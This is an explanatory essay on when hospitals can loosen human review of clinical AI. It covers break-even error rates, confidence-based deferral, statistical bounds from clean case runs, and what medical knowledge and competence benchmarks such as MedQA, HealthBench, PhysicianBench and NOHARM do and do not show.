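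Having either the AI or a human decide each case alone can waste information that they could combine. In *To Ask or Not to Ask*, Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) construct a task with four possible answers that depend on two yes-or-no facts. The AI sees one fact, such as something in the vital signs, and the expert sees the other, such as something in the patient's oral history. Each alone is right half the time, and no way of choosing between them does better. A system that asks the expert for the missing fact is always right. Pugnana and colleagues also derive a rule for when the expert can be asked about only a limited number of cases, which is to ask about those where human input lowers the expected loss the most. These need not be the hardest cases for the AI, since they may be just as hard for the doctor.

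### A worked example

Suppose a hospital puts 1,000 cases through a system that is wrong in 2% of them, with the same costs as before. Without review, the 20 errors cost 20,000. With full review, the hospital pays 5,000 for the reviews, 8,000 for the 8 errors that reviewers miss and 4,900 for the average of 4.9 right answers that they change to wrong ones. The total is 17,900, so full review is cheaper, but only by about 2 per case. This comparison needs only the system's average error rate, which depends on its knowledge coverage and clinical competence.

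Now suppose the system's confidence splits the cases into 800 with a 0.5% error rate and 200 with an 8% error rate. The average is still 2%, but the groups lie on opposite sides of the break-even rate. If clinicians review only the 200, the hospital pays:

- 4,000 for the 4 errors among the unreviewed cases
- 1,000 for the reviews
- 6,400 for the 6.4 errors that reviewers miss
- 920 for the right answers that they spoil

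That comes to 12,320, which is 5,580 less than full review. Reviewing 200 cases at random would cost 19,580, so nearly all of the gain comes from self-assessment. Discrimination makes the split possible, but the hospital needs calibration, or a test on cases with known answers, to know that 0.5% is low enough to leave unreviewed and 8% isn't.

The remaining danger is a gap in the system's knowledge that it doesn't detect. If 20 of the 800 confident cases lie outside its knowledge and it is wrong in 30% of those, they add about 6 errors, all in the group that nobody reviews.

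| Cases | No review | Review all 1,000 | Review only the 200 doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 at 0.5% error, 200 at 8% | 20,000 | 17,900 | 12,320 |
| 780 at 0.5%, 20 at 30%, 200 at 8% | 25,900 | about 20,230 | 18,220 |

Just 20 patients, 2% of the total, reduce the saving over full review from 5,580 to about 2,010. If there were 32 such patients, full review would be cheaper.

Improving the usual confidence scores may not help with these patients. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish "ambiguity rejection", for cases where a model can't separate the right answer from the alternatives, from "novelty rejection", for cases unlike anything in its training data. Many models compare candidate answers without measuring how familiar the case is, so they can assign high confidence to a kind of patient that was absent from their training data. A separate filter can screen for unfamiliar cases.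 If it sent exactly those 20 patients to a clinician, the total would fall to 14,790, restoring most of the saving.

An experiment outside medicine supports the basic policy. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an experiment in which online participants judged whether statements were true, with help from GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. The best policy automated the cases in which the AI was confident and gave the uncertain ones to people. When people saw a confident AI assessment, they were less accurate than the AI alone because they gave it too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues then estimated the effect of switching to GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026. The best policy still sent some cases to people, but it was only negligibly more accurate than full automation. Most clinicians know more about their patients than a layperson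 knows about a random statement, so their judgment might remain useful for longer as AI improves.

### Reviewers are not constants

The example treats *d* and *f* as fixed, but the results are sensitive to both. If reviewers catch 30% of errors instead of 60%, the break-even rate rises to 3.3%. Full review of the original 1,000 cases then costs 23,900, more than no review. Reviewing only the 200 doubtful cases costs 17,120 and is still worthwhile.

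Which cases an AI defers can change how well people review them. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that three methods for deferring cases to people selected a disproportionate share of the rarer class. On chest X-rays, where only about 3% of training images showed a collapsed lung, the methods deferred 38% to 48% of the collapsed lungs when deferring about 10% of images overall. The researchers then had 226 people classify galaxy images that a model had deferred. Participants who saw mostly one type were less accurate on that type than those who saw a balanced set, perhaps because long runs of the same answer made them doubt themselves. The participants were not radiologists, but the result is a reason not to assume that *d* measured on a random sample of cases holds for the deferred ones.

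*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) models a human's answer as depending on whether and how the AI's prediction is displayed, so a designer has to choose how to present the prediction as well as which cases a human checks. The method also lets the cost of asking a human change after training. A specialist's ten minutes may be far harder to spare on a night with three emergencies than on a quiet afternoon, and the break-even error rate should then be higher.

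Reviewers also decide how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error rises with the minutes spent, quickly at first and then more slowly. If an error takes an average of 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with once it has escaped, checking saves time only when the AI's error rate is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that threshold, a reviewer who knows the AI's true error rate and minimises total time leaves a final error rate of about 0.85%, whatever the AI's own rate.Down to that threshold, improving the AI therefore shortens the review but doesn't make the final output safer. Below it, no review is needed.

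Overestimating an AI's reliability wastes more time than underestimating it. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who believes the AI's error rate is a tenth of its true value loses up to 33.5 minutes per task, including the time lost to uncaught errors, while one who believes it is ten times the true value loses 7 minutes. This favours starting with too much supervision rather than too little.

A hospital and its doctors may also weigh the harm from errors and the effort of checking differently. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model workers who choose how carefully to check an AI while their institution bears a different share of the consequences. Workers may rationally skip checks that the institution would want, and a small change in ability or incentives can move them from careful checking to none. In the hospital example above, suppose a doctor bears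 only a tenth of the harm but all of the reviewing effort. Checking is then worthwhile for her only above an error rate of about 9%, so she has no selfish reason to review even the 200 doubtful cases, which are wrong 8% of the time.

### How many supervised cases justify loosening supervision

A hospital that wants to stop reviewing some type of case needs evidence that the error rate is below the break-even rate. The usual evidence is a run of reviewed cases without a serious error. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent cases without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommended this formula to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients, because a surgeon with no complications so far may not have operated enough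 to see one.

For 250 clean cases the bound is 1.2%, and for 1,000 it is 0.3%. Utah's renewal pilot uses these two review counts. Lowering the bound to 0.01% takes 30,000 clean cases.

The number of clean cases a hospital needs depends on how much harm an error could do. With the costs in the worked example, about 180 would be enough. If an error instead costs 100,000 and a spoiled answer only 100, as might happen with a drug that is occasionally fatal, the break-even error rate is about 1 in 11,000, and the hospital needs about 33,000 clean cases. Few hospitals could collect that many for a single task, so most would have to pool their records or keep reviewing the AI's decisions.

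Requiring zero errors also fails many systems that are reliable enough to pass. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% is below the 1.7% threshold, yet it has only about a 40% chance of getting through 180 cases without an error. A longer test can allow a few errors. Three errors in 500 cases still give an upper bound of about 1.5% on the error rate, and the same system has about a 76% chance of making three or fewer.

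*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using a cautious upper bound in later decision calculations can backfire. After 100 clean cases the bound is 3%, so a hospital that used it for *e* in the cost rule would keep reviewing. But expected cost depends on the average of the plausible error rates, not the worst of them. If the hospital had considered every error rate equally likely beforehand, that average would now be about 1%, and review would cost more than it saves. The paper instead recommends a starting estimate based on everything already known, such as the record of similar systems. Still, another 100 reviews cost only 500 in the example, which is worth spending before a hospital loosens supervision for thousands of patients.

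### What breaks these sums

The 3/*n* bound assumes independent cases. If 1,000 renewals come from 200 patients with five renewals each, and the system repeats its mistake every time the same patient returns, the hospital effectively has 200 observations, and the bound is 1.5% instead of 0.3%. Checking the decisions with a second model may add little. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, cautions that agreement among versions from one model family is not independent evidence.

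A clean run also gives much weaker assurance about small groups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, applies the same formula to subgroups, such as those defined by age or sex. If only 40 of the 1,000 patients had failing kidneys, the bound for them is 7.5%.

Audit evidence also weakens with age. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past audits alone can't put any limit on today's error rate, because any audit record is consistent with a system that is now always right and with one that is now always wrong. The hospital therefore has to assume a limit on how fast the error rate can change. Deng adds an allowance that grows with the age of the evidence. If the rate can rise by at most 0.1 percentage points a month and the 1,000 clean cases are six months old on average, the upper bound on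 the error rate rises from 0.3% to 0.9%. No modest allowance covers a new version of the model, so the count of clean cases should start again with each version.

If a hospital stops reviewing an AI's answers, it also loses evidence of whether they are right. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers a setting where answers sent out without expert review provide no such feedback. The hospital can keep auditing a random sample, but this takes up some of the clinician time it wants to save. Deng found this trade-off in simulations on financial fraud data, where sparse audits delayed automation and heavy audits eventually increased the total workload.

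A clean record may also mean that nobody looked hard enough. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search for harm was, and how many patients researchers followed and for how long. If reviewers catch only 60% of errors, the upper bound on the error rate after 1,000 apparently clean cases is 0.5% instead of 0.3%. If they catch 20%, it is 1.5%. Next-day reviews won't detect harm that takes months to appear, such as slow kidney damage.

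Finally, many tests count an AI as right when it agrees with doctors. If doctors are wrong in 30 of 1,000 cases, an AI that gets every case right appears to make 30 errors, while one that copies the doctors' decisions appears to make none. The AI for allocating donated kidneys in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) has this problem, because its developers could compare it only with past decisions. They propose that clinicians review the 113 rules behind the system's automated decisions instead of 21,574 individual organs. Clinicians could then keep a rule, return its cases to humans to decide, or reverse it, even if doctors have followed it for years.

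## Tests of how much medicine a system knows

In the worked example, 20 patients outside the system's knowledge eliminated most of the saving from selective review. Tests of knowledge coverage can find such gaps before they affect patients. Coverage is the fraction of what the system ought to know that it does know, so a coverage figure is meaningless without a list of that required knowledge. "95% coverage" could refer to 1,273 exam questions or to every drug in a hospital's pharmacy, and a system could easily reach 95% on one list but not the other.

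### Licensing exam questions

The usual test of medical knowledge is a set of questions from doctors' exams. MedQA's test set has 1,273 questions in the style of the US licensing exam. Most describe a patient and offer four answers. MedMCQA takes its questions from Indian postgraduate medical entrance exams, and most of them test a single fact.

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, ran 14 models on both sets in September 2026. Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna tied for first place, with 94.7% on MedQA and 83.8% on 1,000 questions from MedMCQA. Human experts score 87% and 90%, respectively. Even the weakest model, the small 2024 model Llama 3.1 8B, passed MedQA with 67.5%. The comparison left out Anthropic's models and Google's general-purpose ones, so the best available scores may be higher.

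Some of the remaining errors may be in the answer keys. Twelve of the models all missed the same 107 of 3,076 questions from four question sets, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same "wrong" answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the answer keys, and it judged 65 of the 107 to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. Models can share a mistake, so clinicians would have to decide which answers are right, but a one-point gap between leading models clearly means little.

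These tests score a system on questions that examiners chose, in proportions they also chose. The questions cover what a new doctor should know in general, but not local protocols or anything newer than the questions themselves. Ye and colleagues treat exam questions as a low-effort check for large gaps in knowledge, suitable for screening systems that only explain or summarise.

### What an average hides

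Suppose a system answers 1,000 exam questions, with these invented results:

| Specialty | Questions | Right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal medicine | 400 | 380 | 95% |
| Surgery | 200 | 186 | 93% |
| Psychiatry | 200 | 186 | 93% |
| Paediatrics | 150 | 138 | 92% |
| Obstetrics | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 920 | 92% |

The average barely depends on obstetrics. If the system knew no obstetrics and guessed among four options, it would still average about 90%, so the 92% is poor evidence that it would be reliable on a maternity ward.

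The obstetrics score is also the least certain, because 30 right answers out of 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 46% to 72%. Measuring a score near 95% to within 3 points takes about 200 questions in each specialty, so a test of 50 specialties would need about 10,000 questions, compared with the 1,273 in MedQA.

Real scores vary by field too. GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, scored 96.3% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam (*Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*) and 76.5% on 149 questions from the Japanese board exam in oral and maxillofacial radiology (*Performance of generative artificial intelligence in oral and maxillofacial radiology*). It scored 87.6% on nephrology questions (*Performance of Reasoning and Comparator Large Language Models on Nephrology Multiple-choice Questions*) and, at its highest reasoning effort, 96.5% on ophthalmology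 questions (*Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering*).

These gaps reflect both the model's knowledge and the difficulty of the exams, since specialist board exams are harder than national licensing exams. *Can GPT-5 Support Licensing Examination Preparation?* offers a somewhat fairer comparison, because the same researchers tested the model on 100 questions in each field. GPT-5 scored 91% in physical therapy, 83% in speech-language pathology and 79% in occupational therapy, though the margins of error for the highest and lowest scores overlap slightly. Testing human specialists on the same questions would help show whether a low score reflects a hard exam or a gap in the model's knowledge.

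### Sampling from a list of medicine

A tester can also sample from a list of medical knowledge instead of relying on what examiners chose to ask. The largest such list is probably the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which merges more than 200 medical vocabularies. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025), which uses the UMLS to check models' answers, reports that it contains 3.4 million concepts and more than 23 million relationships. A tester could draw relationships at random, such as one between a drug and a disease that makes the drug dangerous, turn each into a question and count the right answers. A random sample of 1,000 estimates the share of all the relationships that the system would get right to within about 3 percentage points, however long the list is.

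But the share of UMLS concepts that a system knows isn't a very useful number, because most clinics will never need most of them. For a system that renews prescriptions, a better denominator would be every combination of a drug on its permitted list and a condition or interaction that should stop a renewal. There are few enough of these combinations to test them all.

Exam-style sets also miss much of what a longer list contains. *MedXIAOHE* (2026) compares a large tree of diseases, drugs and other medical entities, extracted from published literature, with existing collections. The tree covered each collection almost completely, scoring 0.95 or more on a measure of semantic overlap. Clinical benchmarks scored only 0.68 for their coverage of the tree, because they lack many of its rare and fine-grained entities. These figures describe question sets rather than models, but a test can't show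 that a model lacks knowledge of an entity if no question covers it. The tree is also limited by its reliance on published literature, which *MedXIAOHE* assumes contains only the majority of known medical knowledge. *Learning from Medical Entity Trees* (2026), which takes the same approach, assumes that open literature contains "the totality of currently known human medical knowledge".

There are several thousand rare diseases, so most can't appear even once in a test the size of MedQA. A rare-disease test needs its own list, with a few questions for each disease. Test designers also have to decide whether to count diseases or patients. A system that knows the 200 most common conditions out of 5,000 covers 4% of diseases but perhaps 90% of visits. The share of visits is the better measure for a walk-in clinic, while a genetics service needs something closer to the share of diseases.

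### Other languages and new guidelines

A language test asks a model the same questions in different languages. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, using 1,089 medical exam questions and four models that assign a probability to each answer option without writing anything. Every model was most accurate in English. Accuracy fell least in German and most in Yoruba, where the drop ranged from 20 to 39 percentage points. The largest drop was from 93% to 54%.

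Models that reason in writing may lose less accuracy, since they scored a few points higher than these models on other tasks. But translated questions keep the original mix of diseases, so they don't test whether a model knows the conditions common where people speak Yoruba.

A test of whether a system's knowledge is up to date should score it only on recommendations that have changed. If guidelines contain 1,000 recommendations and 50 change each year, a system that learned them all perfectly two years ago would now score about 90% overall but zero on the 100 that changed. On old exam questions, the outdated answer can still be marked correct.

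Tests of this kind are still small. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) gave a research model 100 new questions that physicians wrote to cover 2025 guideline updates. The model scored 73%, close to its 75% average on standard benchmarks. The paper concludes that memorised questions did not inflate the benchmark scores. That conclusion is too strong, because with 100 questions the model's true score could be from about 64% to 81%.

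A score also applies only to the configuration of the system that was tested. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* cites a test of guideline-based radiology questions on which GPT-5 scored 88.5% in its instant mode and 96.5% in its thinking mode. If a supplier switches from the thinking mode to the instant mode to save money, the earlier score no longer applies.

### Whether high scores reflect knowledge

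A model can pick the right option without knowing the fact. If it knows a share *k* of the answers and gets a share *g* of the rest right anyway, its score is

s = k + (1 − k)·g

and so k = (s − g)/(1 − g). With blind guessing among four options, *g* is 25%, and a score of 92% means that the model knows about 89% of the answers. If the options give more away, *g* is higher and the same score means less.

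Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, tested language models on an invented organ, the "Glianorex". A physician outlined its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the outline into a textbook of about 35,000 words and wrote multiple-choice questions from it. They produced 488 questions in all, which they also translated into French. The researchers gave the questions, without the textbooks, to 12 general models and two medical ones. No model could have known the answers, yet they averaged 63.8%. Two physicians tried 100 of the questions, and each scored 27%, about what guessing would give.

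DeepSeek-V3, which the researchers studied more closely, answered 70% of the questions correctly, and 46.5% when it saw only the answer options. Its written reasoning used both exam tricks, such as preferring the most specific option, and analogies with real autoimmune diseases.

If *g* were 64% on real exams, a score of 92% would mean that the model knew only 78% of the answers. That estimate is probably too low, because language models wrote the Glianorex questions and may have left cues that other language models pick up and physicians don't. Professional examiners work hard to remove such cues. Still, models that did better on MedQA also tended to do better on the Glianorex questions, so some of what MedQA measures is probably skill at taking tests.

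In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA and replaced the right answer to each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now correct for 68 of them, and six models answered those 68 in both their original and altered forms.

| Model | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% |
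| o3-mini | 96% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% |

The two models trained to reason step by step, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least. Bedi and colleagues read the drops as a sign of pattern matching. Another possibility is that the models had learned from thousands of exam questions that "none of the others" is rarely right. The study had no human comparison, so it doesn't show how much doctors would lose. (Rejecting every option also draws on self-assessment, which a related benchmark, MetaMedQA, tests directly.)

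All of these models are now old. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) made a similar change to questions and tested newer models. On MedQA questions with three wrong options, GPT-5.2, answering without written reasoning, fell from 92% to 74%, while GPT-4o fell from 88% to 59%. GPT-5.2's smaller drop is an improvement, and its true drop may be smaller than measured, because some altered questions may be flawed. *CLEAR* reports no clinician's check of them, and in Bedi's study 32 of 100 questions failed that check. If a question asks for the best next step and the tester deletes that option, the second-best step may become the right answer.

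Nananukul and Kejriwal went further and removed the answer options. The average score across 12 models fell from 82% to 51%. GPT-5.6 Luna, the best without options, fell from about 90% to 66%, and the two models specialised in medicine lost the most. Real patients' cases don't come with four options, so the lower scores seem closer to real use. But the 51% understates what the models know, by an unknown amount, because some of the questions make no sense without their options. One begins "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is", and a model could write many true statements about that tooth without matching the answer key.

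The same study suggests that memorised questions are a smaller problem. When shown only the answer options, the best models could reconstruct about a quarter of the hidden questions, which suggests that they had seen many of them before. With the options visible, models averaged 88% on the questions they could reconstruct and 81% on the others. The overall average was 82%, so this familiarity added little more than a point, although a model may also have seen questions it couldn't reconstruct. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark whose questions can be regenerated, which is a more lasting remedy for memorisation.

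### What retrieval adds

A system can supplement the model's own knowledge with retrieval, which searches a library of documents, such as current guidelines and drug labels, for passages the model then answers from. A hospital can add a new guideline on the day it appears, or a local protocol that no model was trained on. Models can work fairly well with unfamiliar material. In *MemoReason* (2026), a general test of reasoning from given information, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.7% on items with real facts and 92.3% when those facts were replaced with invented content.

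Retrieval fills a gap in a model's knowledge only if the library contains the fact, the search finds it and the model applies it correctly. If these conditions hold 95%, 90% and 95% of the time, retrieval fills about 81% of the gaps. A model that knows 80% of a list unaided would then cover about 96% of it. The remaining 4% will include facts missing from the library, and for a rare disease there may be no guideline to add.

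The sum also assumes that retrieved text does no harm. Ye and colleagues note that searches can return outdated or conflicting documents, and that models sometimes credit a document with claims it doesn't support. *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models* (2026) describes a test that adds retrieved UMLS facts only to questions the model had already got wrong, so it can measure how many errors retrieval corrects but not how many right answers it spoils. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and retrieval corrects 30 of the 100 errors but spoils 4% of the right answers, the model ends up with 6 fewer right answers.

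References make answers easier to check, but only if they are real. According to *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 scored higher than the average senior resident on a postgraduate orthopaedic exam, but a third of the references it gave were fabricated or misrepresented, including some for correct answers. Retrieval can ensure that a cited document exists, but a clinician still has to read it to see whether it supports the answer.

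### What a coverage score can license

A hospital can use coverage scores to decide which topics a system may address. Given the invented results above, it might consider the system for psychiatry but rule it out for obstetrics. Low scores are more decisive than high ones, because a system will mishandle cases that depend on facts it lacks, and may handle patients badly even when it knows the facts. *Evaluating LLMs Across Multi-Cognitive Levels* (2025) found that models were generally good at basic medical knowledge but weaker at more demanding tasks, such as solving problems in clinical scenarios. A high score is therefore a reason to test the system on whole cases, including open-ended ones.

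Excluding a topic works only if the hospital can recognise requests that involve it. A woman who asks to renew her blood pressure tablets, and mentions in passing that she is ten weeks pregnant, has made an obstetric request that looks routine. The hospital would need a rule that checks for pregnancy in every request, whatever the stated topic.

A coverage score can't determine how closely anyone should watch a particular case. A system's 95% score in internal medicine is the same whether the patient has textbook pneumonia or a cough caused by a rare drug reaction. Using that score alone, the hospital could review every case, none, or a random sample, and random sampling saved very little in the worked example. To pick out the doubtful cases, the hospital needs a signal that differs from patient to patient.

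## Tests of how well a system handles a clinical case

A system may correctly answer that lisinopril raises potassium but fail to ask a dizzy patient on lisinopril what else she takes. Exam questions rarely expose this failure because they supply the relevant facts and require one answer. Tests of clinical competence instead give the system a conversation, a referral or a patient's record, and score the whole response.

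### Rubrics written by physicians

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations, most of which a language model generated. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the scoring rubrics. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that each conversation has its own rubric, with a median of 11 criteria.

A rubric item consists of a criterion, a number of points (positive or negative) and a verdict on whether the answer met it, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the sum of the positive points. Suppose a patient on lisinopril writes that she feels dizzy, and the rubric has these invented items:

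| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about other medicines and supplements | +8 | Met | Not met |
| Advises a prompt blood test for potassium and kidney function | +7 | Met | Met |
| Explains when to seek emergency care | +5 | Met | Met |
| Recommends a salt substitute | −8 | Met | Not met |

The grader scores one item at a time. The first item gives 8 points for asking about other medicines, which only answer A does. Both answers score 12 of 20 points overall, or 60%. But many salt substitutes contain potassium, so answer A could put the patient in hospital, while answer B is only incomplete. A hospital would want to see the negative items separately from the average.

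*ClinConsensus*, a Chinese test with 2,500 cases and 30 criteria for each, gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of them. This keeps thin answers from earning points, but it wouldn't catch the salt substitute.

OpenAI's reported HealthBench scores rose quickly, from 32% for GPT-4o to 67% for GPT-5 in its thinking mode. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, doctors could improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them, but the unedited answers of models from April 2025 outscored doctors. By November 2026 the test barely distinguished between current models, so *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that selects and reruns medical benchmarks, dropped it.

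Its successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 conversations in which clinicians ask for help with their work. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*, OpenAI asked physicians to answer the questions in their own specialty, with unlimited time and web access. The physicians scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. In the November results from *InclusionMed*, GPT-6 Astra outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4, with scores above 61 in every type of work, from treatment planning to follow-up.

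This doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra is a better doctor than the physicians. Answers earn rubric points by covering the items on a list, and a specialist writing to a colleague may leave out what the colleague already knows. But about a third of the conversations come from doctors who were trying to make models fail, which should lower the models' scores.

Each of the ten best models overall did best at communicating with patients, where the median score was 69. The lowest medians were 47 for medical calculation and 49 for safety and ethics. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked sixth of 22 models in the project's overall index but scored only 21 on safety and ethics, compared with 62.5 for GPT-6 Astra. A hospital that chose a model by overall rank would miss this difference in safety and ethics scores.

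### Suites of many tasks

Caring for patients involves many kinds of work, so some testers combine benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (2025) introduced MedHELM, a suite that medical and AI experts built around the needs of real healthcare. MedHELM grades written responses, so it doesn't test whether a system can carry out an action in a patient's record.

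*InclusionMed* is a more recent comparison that includes tasks requiring actions. It examined 388 candidate benchmarks, kept four, and added a private one that tests diagnosis. Gemini 4 Argon came first with an average of 49.1 out of 100, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra led on reasoning with 58.7 but scored 36.1 on tasks that require actions, where Fable 5.1 led with 46.1. The best model for advising a doctor may therefore be the wrong one to act freely in the record system.

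The suite also has large gaps. None of the five benchmarks mainly tests help for patients, and 318 of the 338 tasks with an identifiable country are set in the United States.

### Patients who reveal only what the system asks for

Written cases usually contain the important facts, but a real patient may not mention a potassium supplement until asked. In a simulated-patient test, one language model plays the patient from a hidden script, and the system under test has to interview it. PhysicianBench (Liu et al.) cites an early test of this kind, AgentClinic, in which diagnostic accuracy could fall to a tenth of what it was on static questions. The models in it were far weaker than today's, so that ratio is out of date.

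Newer evidence suggests that asking questions remains a weak point. *InclusionMed* sorted the rubric items of HealthBench Professional into eight groups, and seven of the ten best models did worst on gathering and clarifying information. Their pass rates ranged from 55% to 74%. The test stops after one reply, so it can't measure whether a model uses the answers to its questions.

A simulated patient can also fail, for example by withholding a fact that its script allows it to disclose. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, want testers to record separately whether the system made each essential request and whether it got an answer. Otherwise a bug in the simulator would count as a failure of the system.

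Real people are harder to interview than simulated ones. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) cites a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues in which language models working alone identified the condition 94.9% of the time, but people who used the models did no better than a control group. For a chatbot that talks to patients, the 94.9% figure is nearly irrelevant unless the chatbot can get the same facts from them and make itself understood.

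### Shifting a judgement when a new finding arrives

Script concordance tests, which educators developed for doctors, test a single step of reasoning. The test-taker reads a short case, a hypothesis and a new finding, then rates how much the finding should raise or lower confidence in the hypothesis, usually on a scale from −2 to +2. For example, the case might be a man with chest pain, the hypothesis a blood clot in his lung, and the new finding swelling in one calf.

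The questions often have no single right answer, so the test scores each answer by how many experts on a panel chose it. If six of ten experts choose +2, three choose +1 and one chooses 0, an answer of +2 earns full credit, +1 earns half and 0 earns a sixth. Any other answer earns nothing. The score therefore measures agreement with the panel, and a system that reasons better than the panel would lose points.

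McCoy and colleagues gave language models such a test in 2025. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) cites their study as evidence that models have improved less consistently at managing patients than on knowledge tests. This skill matters most for agents that follow patients over time. An agent that approves a renewal on Monday should revise that decision if a high potassium result arrives on Tuesday.

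### Carrying out the work in a patient's record

PhysicianBench tests agents in a working record system. It has 100 tasks with 670 checkpoints in total, and an agent gets credit for a task only if it passes every checkpoint in it. A program verifies the simpler checkpoints. If the right action is to prescribe a statin, for example, the program searches the record for a prescription with the correct drug, dose and frequency. A language model grades the reasoning and the notes. Liu and colleagues adapted the patient records from real ones at Stanford, and a panel of 11 physicians reviewed the tasks.

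The best result rose from 46% in May 2026 to 62% in November, when *InclusionMed* tested newer models. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 62%, Claude Opus 5.5 61%, Gemini 4 Argon 59% and GPT-6 Astra 46%. *InclusionMed* did not test doctors, so it has no human score for comparison.

The all-or-nothing rule explains part of the low scores. Fable 5.1 failed 62 of the 670 checkpoints, about 9%, and as a result failed 38 of the 100 tasks. Whether this is too strict depends on the checkpoint, since a missing referral may delay the patient's care by months, while a missing sentence in a note is a nuisance. Across the ten best models, failure rates were highest for actions such as ordering and prescribing, with a median of 17%.

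### Counting harmful recommendations

The NOHARM study by Wu and colleagues measures harm directly. It uses 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, plus ten variants of each with irrelevant details changed. For each case, the researchers listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 in all, and three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9.

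In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, proposed giving the drug again more slowly, with protective drugs.

In an invented example, all three physicians rate "hold the next dose" 9. A rating of 7 or more means that a good plan should include the action, and a 9 means that leaving it out could cause severe harm. GPT-5.5 gets credit if its plan includes the action, and a plan without it has a severe error of omission. If all three also rate "give the next infusion" 1, a plan that recommends it has a severe error of commission. The overall score weights severe errors 24, moderate ones 8 and mild ones 1. If one physician had rated "hold the next dose" 8, leaving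 it out would have counted as a moderate error, with a third of the weight, because an error counts as severe only if all three physicians rate it that way.

In tests from 2026, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 language models and four clinical products that search medical literature before answering. The clinical products had the lowest rates. Every model did worse on variants of the cases, which changed details that should have made no difference.

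The leading models scored higher than 101 US generalist physicians, who each wrote plans for six cases. The cases came from questions that generalists had felt unable to answer alone, so the comparison tests the doctors where they are weakest. It doesn't show how the models compare with specialists, or with generalists on routine visits.

### Errors that are not on the page

Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in NOHARM. A test that counts only bad advice would give a perfect score to a plan that recommended nothing, but Wu and colleagues calculate that doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of the cases.

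The grading probably exaggerates omissions somewhat. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their grader often counted an action as missing when the plan implied it without stating it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. But the imbalance is large enough to matter for supervision, because omissions are harder to catch. A reviewer can spot a wrong dose by reading the plan, but to notice that a test is missing she has to think through the case herself, which the system was meant to spare her.

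Suppose a system makes 20 severe errors, of which 16 are omissions and 4 are wrong recommendations. If reviewers catch a quarter of the omissions and three quarters of the wrong recommendations, they catch 4 + 3 = 7 errors, or 35%. A hospital that tested its reviewers by planting only wrong recommendations would believe that they catch 75%. Using the costs from the earlier worked example, review is worthwhile when the error rate is above 1.3% if reviewers catch 75% of errors, but only above 2.8% if they catch 35%. The lowest severe-harm rate in NOHARM is 2.9%, so at a 35% catch rate ordinary review of the output would barely be worthwhile. It would be better to change the review, for instance by having the doctor write down her own plan before she reads the system's.

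A second model, preferably from another company, can also check the plan for omissions. Review by a different model improved NOHARM scores by 2.6 percentage points more than a model's review of its own plan did.

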